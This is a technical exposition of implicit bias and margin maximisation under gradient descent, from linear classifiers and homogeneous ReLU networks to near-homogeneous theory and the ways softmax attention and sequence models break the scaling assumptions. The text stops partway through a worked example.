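# Implicit bias and margin maximisation: from two-layer networks to transformers

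## What the margin theorems say about two-layer networks

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples. Modern networks usually have far more weights than there are examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. Most of those settings do badly on new data, but gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find ones that do well. Penalties against complicated solutions cannot fully explain this, because networks often do well without them, as Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. The usual explanation is *implicit bias*, also called implicit regularisation, which is the tendency of a training algorithm to pick one kind of solution among the many that fit the data.

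For classification, the best understood implicit bias is a preference for large margins. Suppose each example $x_i$ has a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and a network with weights $\theta$ outputs a number $f(\theta;x)$ whose sign is its prediction. The product $y_i f(\theta;x_i)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the output moves further from zero on the correct side. The *margin* is the smallest of these products over the training set. Papers published between 2017 and 2020 proved that gradient descent keeps increasing the margin, relative to the size of the weights, long after the network classifies every training example correctly. The proofs cover linear classifiers and networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights. Transformers do not scale that way, so the proofs do not directly apply to them.

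### Linear classifiers

Training minimises a loss, a number that shrinks as the margins grow. For an example with margin $q$, the exponential loss is $e^{-q}$ and the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-q})$, which is almost the same when $q$ is large. Both have an *exponential tail*, meaning they decay like $e^{-q}$ and never reach zero. Once a linear classifier gets every example right, lengthening its weight vector always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without bound during training. Only their direction can converge, but that is enough to determine the classifier's predictions.

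Which direction? Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, answered this for the classifier $f(w;x)=w\cdot x$. They assumed that some $w$ separates the data, that the loss is smooth and decreasing with an exponential tail, and that the step size is small enough. From any starting point, they proved,

$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector satisfying $y_i\,\hat w\cdot x_i\ge 1$ for every example, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets (and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ for the rest). This $\hat w$ is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, a much older classification method that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Nobody put the gap into the training objective. It comes from the tail of the loss: each example pulls on the weights with a force proportional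 to $e^{-q_i}$, so as the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins drown out all the others.

For example, if the data are the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, both with label +1, the constraints are $w_1\ge1$ and $2w_2\ge1$. The shortest vector that satisfies them is $\hat w=(1,\,0.5)$, of length $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.118$. Its margin is 1, so its normalised margin is $1/\sqrt{1.25}\approx0.894$, which is the distance from each point to the decision boundary. The vector $(1,1)$ also classifies both points correctly, but its normalised margin is only $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$.

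Now train with the exponential loss from $w=0$, using *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The two coordinates decouple, and the solution is

$$w_1(t)=\log(1+t),\qquad w_2(t)=\tfrac12\log(1+4t).$$

The weights initially move in the direction $(1,2)$, which has a normalised margin of 0.447, because the data point with the larger norm contributes more to the gradient. The ratio $w_2/w_1$ then drifts from 2 towards 0.5, as the theorem requires, but very slowly. At $t=1{,}000$ the loss is 0.00125 and the normalised margin is 0.857. The margin reaches 0.876 at $t=10^6$ and 0.885 at $t=10^{12}$, still short of 0.894.

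That slowness is general. Soudry and colleagues showed that the training loss falls like $1/t$, while the direction of the weights typically approaches its limit only like $1/\log t$. They saw matching behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory explains that growing weights make the remaining mistakes more confident, so each one adds more to the loss even as their number shrinks. Stopping training when the held-out loss starts to rise may therefore be too early.

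### The theorem for homogeneous networks

A two-layer network passes its input through a layer of hidden units, or neurons, and adds up what comes out:

$$f(\theta;x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(b_j\cdot x),\qquad \sigma(z)=\max(0,z).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. The weights $\theta$ are all the vectors $b_j$ and numbers $a_j$ together. Multiply every weight by some $c>0$. Inside the ReLU, $c\,b_j\cdot x$ comes out as $c\,\sigma(b_j\cdot x)$, and the outer weight contributes another factor of $c$, so the output grows by $c^2$. A function is *homogeneous of degree M* when multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^M$. The two-layer ReLU network therefore has degree 2, and a ReLU network of $L$ layers without bias terms has degree $L$. (A bias term is a constant that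 a layer adds to its result. In the first hidden layer it does no harm, since it scales like any other weight there. A bias on the output grows only by $c$ where the rest grows by $c^2$, and homogeneity is gone.)

Doubling all the weights of a two-layer network thus quadruples its margin without changing any prediction. To remove this effect when comparing networks, one uses the *normalised margin*, which is the margin divided by $\lVert\theta\rVert^M$, where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of the whole weight vector.

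The central result belongs to Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Its premises are these:

1. The network is homogeneous of some degree $M>0$, and its output varies regularly enough with the weights for the chain rule to hold along the training path. ReLU networks without biases qualify.
2. The loss has an exponential tail. The exponential, logistic and cross-entropy losses all do.
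3. At some time $t_0$ the training loss is already below a threshold: 1 for the exponential loss summed over the examples, $\ln 2$ for the logistic loss. A single misclassified example would by itself cost at least that much, so below the threshold every training example is right.
4. Training follows gradient flow. There is a version for ordinary gradient descent with small steps, but it needs an output that is twice continuously differentiable in the weights, and that excludes ReLU.
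5. Training goes on forever, since the result about the final direction concerns the limit of infinite time.

The premises include no conditions on the network's width, its starting point or the distribution of the data. Much of the difficulty is in premise 3, though, because the theorem applies only once the network has fitted the data, and whether it will ever do so is a separate problem.

Under these assumptions the loss goes to zero, the weights grow to infinity, and a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases after $t_0$. For a network of degree 2, the loss falls like $1/(t\log t)$ and the weight norm grows like $\sqrt{\log t}$, which is slower than in the linear case.

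The argument for the smoothed margin is short enough to follow in full. Write $q_i=y_if(\theta;x_i)$, $\rho=\lVert\theta\rVert$ and $\mathcal L=\sum_i e^{-q_i}$, and define

$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)}{\rho^{M}}.$$

With $n$ examples, $\log(1/\mathcal L)$ lies within $\log n$ of the true margin, so the error from smoothing is at most $\log n/\rho^M$ and vanishes as the weights grow. Homogeneity enters through an identity of Euler's: the inner product of $\theta$ with the gradient of $q_i$ equals $M q_i$. It gives the rate at which the weights lengthen,

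$$\tfrac12\frac{d\rho^2}{dt}=M\sum_i e^{-q_i}q_i\;\ge\;M\,\mathcal L\log\frac1{\mathcal L},$$

where the inequality holds because every $q_i$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$. Gradient flow also loses loss at a rate equal to its squared speed, and that speed is at least the speed of its outward motion:

$$-\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=\Big\lVert\frac{d\theta}{dt}\Big\rVert^2\ge\Big(\frac{d\rho}{dt}\Big)^2=\tfrac12\frac{d\rho^2}{dt}\cdot\frac{d\log\rho}{dt}.$$

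Divide by the lengthening rate, use its lower bound, and the result is

$$\frac{d\log\rho}{dt}\le\frac1M\,\frac{d}{dt}\log\log\frac1{\mathcal L},$$

which rearranges to $\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma\ge0$. The step that throws something away is the one that ignores sideways motion. Whenever the direction of the weights turns at all, $\tilde\gamma$ strictly rises. The plain normalised margin may still dip for a moment, but it cannot stray far from a quantity that only goes up.

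Lyu and Li checked the prediction on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The normalised margin of a convolutional network kept growing after the network had fitted the data. It reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, and about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss shrank. A network with bias terms, which premise 1 excludes, showed the same growth. This was an early hint that margin growth doesn't require exact homogeneity. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have since proved similar results in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* for near-homogeneous networks, which satisfy the scaling rule up to an error that grows more slowly than the output.

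### Where the direction ends up

A margin that never falls could still stall at a poor value. To describe where training ends, Lyu and Li set up the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(\theta;x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

which amounts to maximising the normalised margin. They proved that any direction the weights keep returning to is the direction of a *KKT point* of this problem. The initials stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, and a KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Here the conditions require that $\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla q_i(\theta)$, with every multiplier $\lambda_i$ non-negative, and zero unless example $i$ sits exactly on its constraint. In the two-point example above, $\hat w=1\cdot(1,0)+0.25\cdot(0,2)$, so the multipliers are 1 and 0.25 and both constraints are tight.

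The proof left open whether the weights might circle among several directions forever. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) rules this out by showing that the path of $\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ on the unit sphere has finite length and hence a single limit, a property called *directional convergence*. The proof also assumes that the network is *definable*, a technical condition that excludes functions with endless oscillation. ReLU, max-pooling and convolutional layers all meet it. Without this condition, directional convergence can fail, as it does for a smooth homogeneous function called the Mexican hat, on which gradient flow spirals and never settles on a direction.

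Networks with skip connections or biases are still definable, but they aren't homogeneous, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Ji and Telgarsky also trained a DenseNet, which has many skip connections, on CIFAR-10 and found that its normalised margins settled much as those of a homogeneous network did. They left the explanation as an open problem.

They also ran those experiments with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples, whereas the proofs used gradient flow. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, narrowed that gap by showing that constant-step stochastic training of ReLU networks also drives the weight direction towards the set of KKT points. Their proof assumes a stronger form of premise 3, in which the normalised margin eventually stays above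 some positive value, whereas Lyu and Li needed only one moment of low loss.

### A KKT point may be a poor margin

For the linear classifier, satisfying the KKT conditions is equivalent to having the largest margin, because the problem is convex. This equivalence fails for a ReLU network, where a KKT point may not maximise the margin, just as a point of zero slope may be a saddle point rather than a minimum. This is a serious objection to the theory. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, found that the limit can fail to be even a local optimum. Their simplest example has two data points and two hidden neurons.

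The points are $x_1=(1,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(-1,\tfrac14)$, both with label +1. If the first neuron is initially active on both points with a positive output weight, and the second is active on neither, then the second neuron has zero gradient and its weights never change. The first neuron's weights grow without bound, so the second's share of the parameter norm goes to zero, and training converges to the direction $b_1=(0,2)$, $a_1=2$, $b_2=0$, $a_2=0$. Both margins equal $2\cdot(2\cdot\tfrac14)=1$, the squared norm is $4+4=8$, and multipliers of 2 on each example satisfy the KKT conditions.

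Using a separate neuron for each example would require a much smaller norm. With one neuron pointed at $x_1$ and the other at $x_2$, each needs a squared norm of only 1.94 to reach margin 1, for a total of 3.88. This raises the normalised margin from 0.125 to 0.258. There are also improvements close to the current solution. If the first neuron is tilted to $(0.01,\,1.96)$, its margin on $x_1$ is still 1 and its margin on $x_2$ drops to 0.96. The second neuron can supply the missing 0.04 with a squared norm of about 0.08, which brings the total to 7.92 instead of 8. The first-order conditions don't detect this improvement because both weights of the second neuron are zero, and changing either one alone has no effect on the output.

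Vardi and colleagues correctly note that the bad start has a constant probability under ordinary random initialisation, that small shifts of the data do not repair it, and that other pairs of points make the shortfall arbitrarily large. But the probability is small. If the neurons start in uniformly random directions, this configuration comes up in roughly 0.6% of runs, and the more extreme versions, with the two points almost opposite each other, are rarer still. In a wider network, about five neurons in six would respond to exactly one of the two points, and only a few of those are needed to escape the bad start.

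They also show that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum. A two-layer ReLU network without shared weights reaches at least a local optimum if, in the limit, every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example, but it can miss the global one. Convolutional networks, which share weights between positions, do not have even this local guarantee.

### Infinitely many neurons

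One remedy for a missing neuron is to start with neurons pointing in every direction. Chizat and Bach (2020) do this in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* by letting the number of hidden neurons go to infinity, so that a distribution over neurons describes the network instead of a list of weights. They prove that in this limit gradient flow ends at a global maximum of the margin.

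The result also changes what kind of statement the theory makes. The theorem of Lyu and Li concerns *parameter space*: it describes a short weight vector, and the function which those weights compute remains implicit. Chizat and Bach describe the function itself. Write $f$ as a weighted mixture of neurons of unit length, and take the smallest total weight that any such mixture needs. That total is the *variation norm* $\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal F_1}$, and training selects the function that solves

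$$\max_{\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal F_1}\le1}\ \min_i\ y_if(x_i).$$

A limit on total weight favours functions built from few neurons, so the decision boundaries are piecewise straight. Training only the output layer leads instead to a kernel support vector machine, a linear classifier on fixed features, with smooth boundaries. When the labels depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input, Chizat and Bach's bound on the error of the variation-norm solution depends on those directions, while the bound for the kernel solution worsens with the full dimension. In their experiments with 1,000 hidden ReLU units, training both layers gave lower test error than training only the output layer.

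This is the strongest margin theorem for a nonlinear network, but it also has the most caveats. Chizat and Bach assume that training converges in direction, which Ji and Telgarsky proved at finite width. The main theorem requires a differentiable neuron, so it covers the squared ReLU. For the ordinary ReLU, they have only a partial result, under an assumption they consider arguably too strong. No convergence rate is known, either in training time or in the number of neurons. Ji and Telgarsky proved an approximate version for finite networks of squared ReLUs. If, at some time in training, every direction still has a neuron within $\epsilon$ of it and every neuron is within $\epsilon$ of its own final direction, the limiting margin is at most $4\epsilon$ below the infinite-width optimum.

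Such coverage is a strong assumption late in training. Wang and Ma (2023), in *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks*, followed a two-layer ReLU network from random weights to convergence. The dataset had two distinct points separated by a small angle, one per class, with more copies of one than of the other. Early in training, some neurons switched off permanently and the rest collapsed into two directions. The final direction of the weights depended on their initial values and was not even a local maximum of the margin, although the network could be wide. The setting differs from that of Chizat and Bach because the output weights are fixed, which makes the degree of homogeneity 1. Still, the result shows that starting with a wide network does not guarantee varied neuron directions at the end of training.

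### The phases of training

Theorems about infinite time have little to say about the road there, and for simple networks that road has recognisable stretches.

A network with very small initial weights learns in steps. The loss stays nearly flat while the weights are near a saddle point, then drops as they move to the next one and the network learns something new. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes this process for two-layer networks. During the fitting stage that follows, the loss falls below the threshold of premise 3 and the network classifies every training example correctly. In the next stage, late margin growth, the norm of the weights grows, their direction changes ever more slowly, and the normalised margin slowly increases.

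The boundaries between phases depend heavily on the starting weights. With a large initialisation, Chizat and Bach saw a ReLU network first approach the maximum-margin solution of a *lazy* model, whose internal features barely change, and only later move to the variation-norm solution. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that such a delayed switch can produce grokking, in which good test accuracy arrives long after perfect training accuracy. Their proof covers homogeneous networks with large initial weights and a small penalty on weight size.

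### One transformer layer in formulas

A transformer reads a sequence of $T$ tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a vector of $d$ numbers, and stacking these vectors as rows gives a matrix $X$. One layer turns $X$ into a new matrix $Y$ of the same shape, in two stages:

$$H=X+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(X)),\qquad Y=H+\mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}(H)).$$

The terms $X$ and $H$ that pass through unchanged are the *residual connections*, the same device as the skip connections above. LN is *layer normalisation*, which acts on each row $z$ separately:

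$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=g\odot\frac{z-\mathrm{mean}(z)}{\mathrm{std}(z)}+b.$$

Layer normalisation shifts and rescales the entries of $z$ to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiplies each entry $i$ by a trainable gain $g_i$ and adds a trainable offset $b_i$. Some designs place the normalisation after each addition, and many recent models do not subtract the mean.

Attention lets tokens exchange information. With $Z=\mathrm{LN}(X)$ and rows $z_1,\dots,z_T$, token $t$ gives token $j$ the attention weight

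$$S_{tj}=\frac{\exp\!\big(z_tWz_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\exp\!\big(z_tWz_k^{\top}/\sqrt{d_k}\big)},\qquad W=W_QW_K^{\top}.$$

The function that turns scores into positive weights summing to 1 is the *softmax*: scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts the query weights $W_Q$ and the key weights $W_K$, each with $d_k$ columns, and their product $W$ is the *key-query matrix*, which fixes how strongly each token attends to each other token. In a language model that predicts the next token, the sums run only over tokens up to position $t$. The attention weights then mix the tokens, and two more matrices, for values and output, transform the mixture:

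$$\mathrm{Attn}(Z)=S\,Z\,W_VW_O.$$

Real models run several such attention heads side by side and add the results.

The feed-forward part applies the two-layer network of this section to each token separately, now with a vector as output:

$$\mathrm{FF}(Z)=\sigma(ZW_1)\,W_2.$$

For sequence classification with labels ±1, the model's output is the inner product of the last row $y_T$ of the final layer with an output vector $v$, so $f(\theta;X)=y_T\cdot v$, and the margin is defined as before. A language model has one output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct next token minus the highest score among the other tokens.

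## Why attention breaks the scaling assumption

The proof that the normalised margin rises uses homogeneity in a single step, Euler's identity $\langle\nabla q_i,\theta\rangle=Mq_i$. In a transformer this identity fails for every $M$, because residual connections add terms of different degrees and softmax returns weights between 0 and 1 however large the scores become. The error from residual connections grows more slowly than the output, so it matters less as the weights grow, but the error from softmax can grow as fast as the output.

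### An error that the margin can outgrow

Cai and colleagues build their theory of near-homogeneous networks on a limit to this error. Write $\rho$ for $\lVert\theta\rVert$. A network $f$ is *near-homogeneous of degree M*, for a whole number $M\ge1$, if there are polynomials $p$ and $r$ of degree at most $M$, with non-negative coefficients, such that for every training input and all weights

$$\big|\langle\nabla f,\theta\rangle-Mf\big|\le p'(\rho),\qquad \lVert\nabla f\rVert\le r'(\rho).$$

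The primes denote derivatives, so the error in Euler's identity can grow at most like $\rho^{M-1}$, while the output can grow like $\rho^M$. For a two-layer ReLU network with a bias $c$ on its output, the inner product is $2f-c$ instead of $2f$. Since $|c|\le\rho$, we can choose $p'(\rho)=\rho$, so the network is near-homogeneous of degree 2.

To repair the proof, Cai and colleagues subtract an allowance for the error from the smoothed margin. With $\mathcal L$ again the exponential loss summed over the examples, their *modified margin* is

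$$\hat\gamma=\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L)-p_a(\rho)}{\rho^{M}}.$$

The allowance $p_a$ is a polynomial of degree at most $M-1$. Its coefficients are those of $p'$, with the coefficient of $\rho^i$ divided by $M-i$ and the constant term by $M-\tfrac12$. The lengthening rate now has only the weaker lower bound $\mathcal L\,(M\log\frac1{\mathcal L}-p'(\rho))$, and the same steps as in the homogeneous proof lead to

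$$\frac{d\log\hat\gamma}{dt}\;\ge\;\frac{M p_a(\rho)-p'(\rho)-\rho\,p_a'(\rho)}{\log(1/\mathcal L)-p_a(\rho)}\cdot\frac{d\log\rho}{dt}.$$

The coefficients of $p_a$ ensure that the numerator is never negative. The denominator is positive only while $\mathcal L<e^{-p_a(\rho)}$. The new premise, called *strong separability*, is that the loss falls below this threshold at some point in training. After that, the loss stays below the threshold. For a homogeneous network, $p_a$ is zero and the threshold is 1, as before.

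The new threshold can be far stricter. For the network with an output bias, $p_a(\rho)=\rho$, so at a weight norm of 10 the loss must be below $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. As the weights grow, the loss will eventually fall below the threshold if the normalised margin stays above some positive number, because the unnormalised margin then grows like $\rho^M$ and $p_a(\rho)$ grows no faster than $\rho^{M-1}$. But a lasting positive margin is much of what the theorem is meant to establish. Cai and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist whenever the leading part of the network can separate the data, since weights that separate the data can be scaled up until they meet the threshold. Their proof that training reaches such weights covers only a small example, a leaky-ReLU network with two hidden units and skip connections, trained from zero on linearly separable data that are symmetric about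 the origin.

The leading part has a formal definition, the *homogenisation* of the network:

$$f_{\mathsf H}(\theta;x)=\lim_{r\to\infty}\frac{f(r\theta;x)}{r^{M}}.$$

The function $f_{\mathsf H}$ is exactly homogeneous of degree $M$ and differs from $f$ by at most $p_a(\rho)$. In the example with the output bias, $f_{\mathsf H}$ is the same network without the bias.

Given near-homogeneity and strong separability, most of the homogeneous theory still holds. The modified margin never decreases under gradient flow, and it approaches the normalised margin, which therefore rises almost monotonically. The weights grow without bound and converge in direction to a KKT point of the margin problem from the previous section, with $f_{\mathsf H}$ in place of $f$. Cai and colleagues extend these results to gradient descent with any fixed step size, provided that the network is smooth enough and the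 loss is already small compared with the inverse of the step size.

The KKT conclusion also requires the gradient of $f$ to approach a continuous gradient of $f_{\mathsf H}$. This excludes ReLU networks. It also excludes ordinary networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, because the homogenisation of a GELU network is a ReLU network. Margin growth and directional convergence still hold for both kinds of network under gradient flow. The bound on the relative gap between the modified and the plain margin shrinks slowly, like $(\log t)^{-1/M}$. For $M=5$, that factor is still 0.59 at $t=10^6$.

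### Computing the degree of a network

Cai and colleagues also give rules for finding the degree of a network from its parts. Each block has two degrees $(M,N)$, where $M$ is its degree in its own weights and $N$ is its degree in its input. A linear layer with a bias has degrees $(1,1)$, with or without a ReLU or GELU applied to its output. If a block of degrees $(M',N')$ feeds into one of degrees $(M,N)$, the result has degrees $(M+NM',\,NN')$. When a network adds two blocks, the sum takes the larger $M$ and the larger $N$. A skip connection copies its input and has no weights, so its degrees are $(0,1)$.

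Consider a network with two residual blocks and an output vector $v$:

$$x_1=x+B_1\sigma(A_1x),\qquad x_2=x_1+B_2\sigma(A_2x_1),\qquad f=v\cdot x_2.$$

Each branch $B\sigma(A\,\cdot)$ has degrees $(1+1\cdot1,\,1)=(2,1)$, and adding the skip connection leaves these unchanged. Two such blocks in sequence have degrees $(2+1\cdot2,\,1)=(4,1)$. The output vector adds one to the first degree, so the whole network is near-homogeneous of degree 5. If every vector and matrix has one entry, the input is 1 and the weights are positive, then $f=v(1+A_1B_1)(1+A_2B_2)$. Setting every weight to 1, then 2, then 4, then 8 gives outputs of 4, 50, 1,156 and 33,800. Successive doublings of the weights therefore multiply the output by 12.5, 23.1 and 29.2, and these factors approach $2^5=32$ as the weights grow.

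The highest-degree term is $v\cdot B_2\sigma(A_2B_1\sigma(A_1x))$, which is the same network with the skip connections deleted. So the limiting margin problem is that of a plain network. Strong separability also implies that this plain network already classifies every training example correctly when the theorem takes effect. This is a strong requirement for a deep residual network in which each branch only slightly corrects what the skip connection carries.

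By these rules, the image-recognition networks ResNet and DenseNet qualify if they contain no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using averages over a batch of examples), and their degree equals their number of layers. This answers the question Ji and Telgarsky left open about margins in networks with skip connections, but only for versions without normalisation. Several parts of modern transformers also qualify. SwiGLU, a feed-forward activation that passes one linear map of the input through a smooth gate and multiplies the result by another linear map, has degrees $(2,2)$. Linear attention, which uses the raw scores as attention weights, has degrees $(2,3)$, and attention with ReLU in place of softmax has degrees $(4,3)$.

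Because attention has degree 3 in its input, the degree in the weights grows rapidly with depth. If we remove layer normalisation from the transformer layer in the previous section and replace softmax with ReLU, attention with its skip connection has degrees $(4,3)$, the feed-forward part has $(2,1)$, and the whole layer has $(6,3)$. Two layers then have degree 24 in the weights, and twelve have degree 1,594,320. The theorem holds for such a model, given strong separability, but the weight norm grows like $(\log t)^{1/M}$, where $M$ is the degree in the weights, so with twelve layers it would barely change in any realistic amount of training.

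Cai and colleagues state that softmax and normalisation layers violate their definitions, and that softmax attention therefore does too. These layers have bounded outputs, which suggests a degree of 0, but the theory has content only for degrees of 1 and above. Cai and colleagues leave an extension to future work.

### A single attention head

A head with three weights is enough to show what goes wrong. Let a sequence have two tokens. The first has score $kq$ and value $v$, and the second has score 0 and value 0, where $k$, $q$ and $v$ are the key, query and value weights. (This $q$ has no index and is not a margin.) Softmax over two scores reduces to the logistic function $s(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, so the output is

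$$f=v\cdot s(kq).$$

With $a=kq$, the inner product in Euler's identity is

$$v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v}+k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial k}+q\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial q}=f+2\,v\,a\,s'(a).$$

For degree 1, the error is therefore $2va\,s'(a)$. With $a$ fixed at 1, the error is $0.39v$ and the output is $0.73v$. Both grow in proportion to $v$, but near-homogeneity of degree 1 requires the error to stay below a constant.

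Raising the degree does not make the theorem apply. Degree 2 fails the gradient condition because at $k=0$ the derivative with respect to $k$ is $vq/4$, which can grow like $\rho^2$, while the definition allows growth only like $\rho$. From degree 3 upwards the head satisfies both inequalities, but $f(r\theta)/r^3$ goes to zero for all weights, so the homogenisation is zero everywhere. Since $f$ differs from its homogenisation by at most $p_a(\rho)$, the margin can never exceed $p_a(\rho)$. Strong separability requires the margin to exceed $p_a(\rho)$, so no setting of the weights satisfies the theorem's premise.

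A numerical example shows the same thing. With $v=k=q=1$, the output is 0.731. Doubling all three weights multiplies it by about 2.69, and doubling them again multiplies it by about 2.04. With further doublings the factor approaches 2, because nearly all the attention weight is already on the first token and only the change in $v$ still has much effect. If $q=-1$ instead, the first doubling shrinks the output from 0.269 to 0.036, and the second reduces it to nearly zero.

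One could object that the definition asks too much. It covers all weights, including many that training never visits, and when $kq$ is large and positive the head is very nearly homogeneous of degree 1. On a single example with label +1 the objection is right. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, starting from $v=k=q=1$, the equations of motion combine to

$$v\,\frac{dv}{da}=\frac{1+e^{a}}{2a},$$

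so $v^2$ grows roughly like $e^a/a$. By the time $v$ reaches 10, $a$ is about 6.2, and the first token receives 99.8% of the attention. The error has fallen from 0.39 to 0.25, while the output has risen from 0.73 to nearly 10. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) identifies this tendency in softmax more generally. When gradient flow trains values and scores together, attention drifts towards low-entropy distributions, which put most of their weight on few tokens, even where more even distributions could represent the same predictor.

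The data can prevent that concentration, however. Add a second example with label +1 in which the useful token is the one with score 0. Suppose it carries the value $3v$, and the token with score $kq$ carries nothing. The two outputs are

$$f_1=v\,s(a),\qquad f_2=3v\,\big(1-s(a)\big),$$

and full attention to either token ruins one of them. For a given $v$, the smaller margin is largest at $s(a)=\tfrac34$, where $a=\log3\approx1.10$. Gradient flow settles there while $v$ grows without bound. Both outputs tend to $0.75v$, and the errors in Euler's identity tend to $0.41v$ for the first example and $1.24v$ for the second. No amount of further training reduces these proportions.

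The limiting direction also loses information in this small case, which is a worse problem than the missing premise. As $v$ grows, $k$ and $q$ stay close to fixed values, so the direction of the weight vector $(v,k,q)$ tends to $(1,0,0)$. A head with exactly that direction has $kq=0$ and splits its attention evenly, which gives outputs of $0.5v$ and $1.5v$ instead of $0.75v$ each. The limiting direction determines every prediction of a linear classifier, but here it does not determine which token the head attends to, so a theorem about it would leave out the most interesting part of the solution. Quasi-homogeneity gets around this difficulty by letting groups of weights scale at different rates, while the first results on token selection do so by holding the values fixed and training only the attention scores.

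### Sequences of different lengths

Sequence models can break the scaling assumption even without softmax. If a model applies the same weights once per step, examples that need different numbers of steps have margins of different degrees in those weights. Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026) analyse margin maximisation in this case in *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*.

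In their autoregressive model, the input is a list of $D$ numbers. The model predicts the next number as a weighted sum of the last $D$, appends it to the list, and repeats this for $T$ steps. The sign of the final number is the predicted label. For $D=2$ the outputs after one step and after two steps are

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_1w_2\,x_1+(w_1+w_2^2)\,x_2.$$

Doubling the weights doubles the first output and can nearly quadruple the second. The other main model, a linear *state space model*, keeps a hidden vector, multiplies it by a matrix $A$ at every token, and adds a term for the new token. In a sequence of length $l$, the first token's term is multiplied by $A$ a total of $l-1$ times, so the output has a higher degree in the weights for longer sequences.

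The theorem for near-homogeneous networks does not cover this case. Assigning the highest degree to all examples makes the leading term vanish for the shorter ones, so strong separability is impossible, as it is for the attention head. Separate scaling rates for $w_1$ and $w_2$ do not help either, because in the two-step formula $w_1+w_2^2$ needs rates of 1 and ½, while $w_1w_2$ needs rates that add up to 1.

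Katzhendler and colleagues replace the degree of the formula, the *algebraic degree*, with the degree that training actually uses. Suppose the weights $w(t)$ grow without bound and converge to a direction $\bar w$. The margin $m$ of an example has *effective degree* $\nu$ if

$$\frac{m(w(t))}{\lVert w(t)\rVert^{\nu}}\;\to\;C\,m^{\nu}(\bar w)\neq0$$

for some constant $C>0$, where $m^{\nu}$ is the part of the polynomial with degree exactly $\nu$, and if division by any higher power gives a limit of zero. The gradient must behave in the same way with exponent $\nu-1$. For example, $w_1+(w_2-w_3)^2$ has algebraic degree 2, but along the path $w=(t,t,t)$ the square is always zero and the effective degree is 1.

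Their theorem concerns gradient descent on the exponential loss with step sizes that never increase. It assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the weights converge in direction, and that the margin of each example $i$ has a whole-number effective degree $\nu_i$. The limit is then the direction of a KKT point of

$$\min_w\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i^{\nu_i}(w)\ge0\ \text{for all } i,\qquad C_i\,m_i^{\nu_i}(w)\ge1\ \text{for } i\in Z,$$

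where $Z$ is the set of examples with the lowest effective degree. Only these examples have to reach a margin of 1. The model just has to put the others on the correct side.

The exponential tail is again the reason. An example whose margin grows like $\lVert w\rVert^{\nu}$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $\lVert w\rVert^{\nu-1}e^{-\gamma\lVert w\rVert^{\nu}}$, for some $\gamma>0$. Suppose two examples have $\gamma=1$ and effective degrees 1 and 2. At a weight norm of 10, their loss terms are $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-100}$, and the second example supplies less than one part in $10^{37}$ of the gradient. In a homogeneous network, the examples with the smallest margins also dominate the gradient, but all margins grow at the same power of the norm, so an example that contributes little can later have the smallest margin and contribute more. When effective degrees differ, the share of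 the gradient from an example of higher degree does not recover as the norm grows. This produces a *length bias* if additional steps raise the effective degree, because the shortest training sequences then determine the final classifier.

How often does the effective degree fall below the algebraic one? Katzhendler and colleagues first give an autoregressive example with four steps and the margin

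$$w_1+2w_2w_4+w_3^2+3w_3w_4^2+w_4^4.$$

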